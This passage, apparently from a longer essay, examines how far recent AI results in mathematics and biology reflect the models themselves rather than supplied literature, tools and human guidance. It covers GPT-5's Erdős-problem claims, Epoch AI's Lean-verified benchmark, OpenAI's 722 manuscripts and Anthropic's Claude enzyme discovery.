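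A small shift can still greatly increase a model's accuracy. If one sample in 1,000 is correct and a checker recognises it, drawing 1,000 samples raises the success rate from 0.1% to 63% while shifting the distribution by only 5.4 bits. A scoring rule that preferred long answers could shift the distribution just as far without making the model more accurate. The limit therefore measures how much selection took place, but whether that selection improves accuracy depends on the quality of the checker.

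The limit, like the pass@k formula, does not apply to an agent that reads an error message and revises its proof. Such an agent can end up much further from where it began.

### Ten problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems, which Bloom collects on erdosproblems.com. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts Bloom's objection that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed.

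The decisive inputs were therefore other people's papers, and the label taken as evidence of novelty meant less than OpenAI's researchers assumed. The Decoder mentions no budget, number of attempts or baseline. Running GPT-5 on the same problems with search switched off would have been an easy way to learn more. A correct proof would then have come either from its memory of the papers or from its own reasoning, and comparing it with the published proofs might have helped to show which. The episode shows that GPT-5 was useful for finding literature, but not whether it could have proved any of the ten results.

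Later claims that AI systems solved Erdős problems have held up better. Bloom has credited them with solving several famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, though he says many of the other problems they solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Bloom and Tom Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, built a benchmark that avoids most of these difficulties. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

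One of the two was Problem 74, about infinite networks of points and lines. Suppose we can colour any n points in the network with two colours, so that joined points differ, after deleting at most f(n) lines. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grows. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are always enough if f grows slowly enough. The solution cost $218 and took 15 hours.

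The outside inputs are unusually clear. The agents had no network connection and nobody gave them hints during the run, but they had Lean and its mathematical library, Python, a computer algebra system and an archive of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the latest published training cutoff of any model tested by 29 October was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems.

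A program called Comparator compiled each submission in isolation, confirmed that it proved exactly the required statement, and replayed the proof through Lean's core. It allowed only Lean's three standard axioms. Every accepted conclusion therefore follows from those axioms, and the papers in the archive cannot have supplied an unproved premise. They may have suggested a method, but nobody has reported testing this by running Astra on these conjectures without the archive.

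Because the baseline is other models with the same tools, the result is good evidence about the models but weak evidence about the tools. The comparison between models is also somewhat uncertain, since a model that fails at all 68 conjectures could still have an average success rate as high as 4%, which is above Astra's 3%. Repeated runs give a firmer result. Astra solved Problem 74 in all six of its attempts and Problem 126 in all four, each time for less than $300, while each of the other models had failed at both.

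With larger budgets and some changes to the agent, Astra solved three more conjectures, two of them in only one attempt out of three. Together, these attempts cost more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures failed, with at most five attempts per conjecture. Five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 45%, so these results don't show that Astra could not solve those conjectures.

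Bloom and Adamczewski also checked whether Astra kept finding the same argument. On a first reading, the six disproofs of Problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of Problem 126 also contain three. This variety makes it less likely that Astra was reproducing a single text from its training data. It is unknown whether Astra could have found any of these arguments without Lean's error messages, or whether its pretrained version could have found them with the same tools.

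### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Dividing 722 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate, because some groups contain several papers on the same result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also release the problems the model failed to solve.

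The average result used as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most results followed one fixed procedure. The exceptions include two of the most prominent results, one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and the other a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture. The three-hour average is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power those two required.

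About 42% of the collection's main results have a formal proof checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, revised 14 others to fix problems with their proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, but OpenAI says it found the error in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

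Outside reviewers have been cautious and divided. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Bad writing slows down human review, which is the only check available for the results without a Lean proof.

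Some of the results have stronger support. Epoch AI counted 17 of its 68 Erdős conjectures as solved by 29 October, and it links to the Lean proofs. It says that OpenAI's release solved many of them at once. Bloom had chosen or reviewed the formal statements of these conjectures before the release. If the new proofs use those statements, there is less risk that a proof is correct but proves the wrong statement.

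The inputs are much harder to trace than in Epoch's experiment. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, and some mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. Finding those questions would then be part of the achievement, whereas a specialist's choice of question might have been a substantial hint. Two mathematicians have also alleged that OpenAI used their data and ideas in an earlier result, from September, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. OpenAI denies this.

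OpenAI has not published a baseline that separates the model's contribution from that of its tools. Because it has not released the model either, outsiders cannot rerun it with an input removed. A Lean proof establishes that a result is correct, but not whether the model reached the idea alone.

### The enzyme system and the unpublished thesis

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) had reported that Claude found the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. The system involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for this enzyme sits next to a series of repeated DNA sequences. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

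Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes how about 950 Claude agents, working for 21 hours, gathered more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases from genetic databases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed those to around 20. One agent then noticed repeats beside a gene that earlier research had described.

The databases supplied facts that no model could have worked out from its weights, so the useful baseline for finding the pattern is a team of biologists, or an ordinary search program, with the same databases, rather than the unaided model. Anthropic estimates that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months, but nobody ran the comparison.

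Zimmer writes in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that people also supplied inputs that included five example enzymes, and that the exact prompts remain undisclosed. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had used Claude for much of the work. He told elDiarioAR (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*) that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators.

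Mestre says he has no proof that any of this reached the model behind the discovery. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it is more plausible that Anthropic's scientists brought more prior knowledge and guidance to the search than they described. Anthropic told Zimmer that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system.

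In the laboratory, Anthropic's team put the repeated DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and found that it produced small RNA molecules, as it also did in data from a 2022 study of an infecting virus. The DNA sequence alone did not establish this. The team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, let alone that the system can edit genes.

Publishing the prompts and the agents' logs would show how much guidance the scientists gave. To test whether the findings had leaked into the training data, Anthropic could ask the same model, without a database, what lies beside these genes in the viruses. A specific, correct description would suggest that the weights already contained the pattern. Failure would be weaker evidence that they did not, since even the strongest models often fail to recall facts they have stored.
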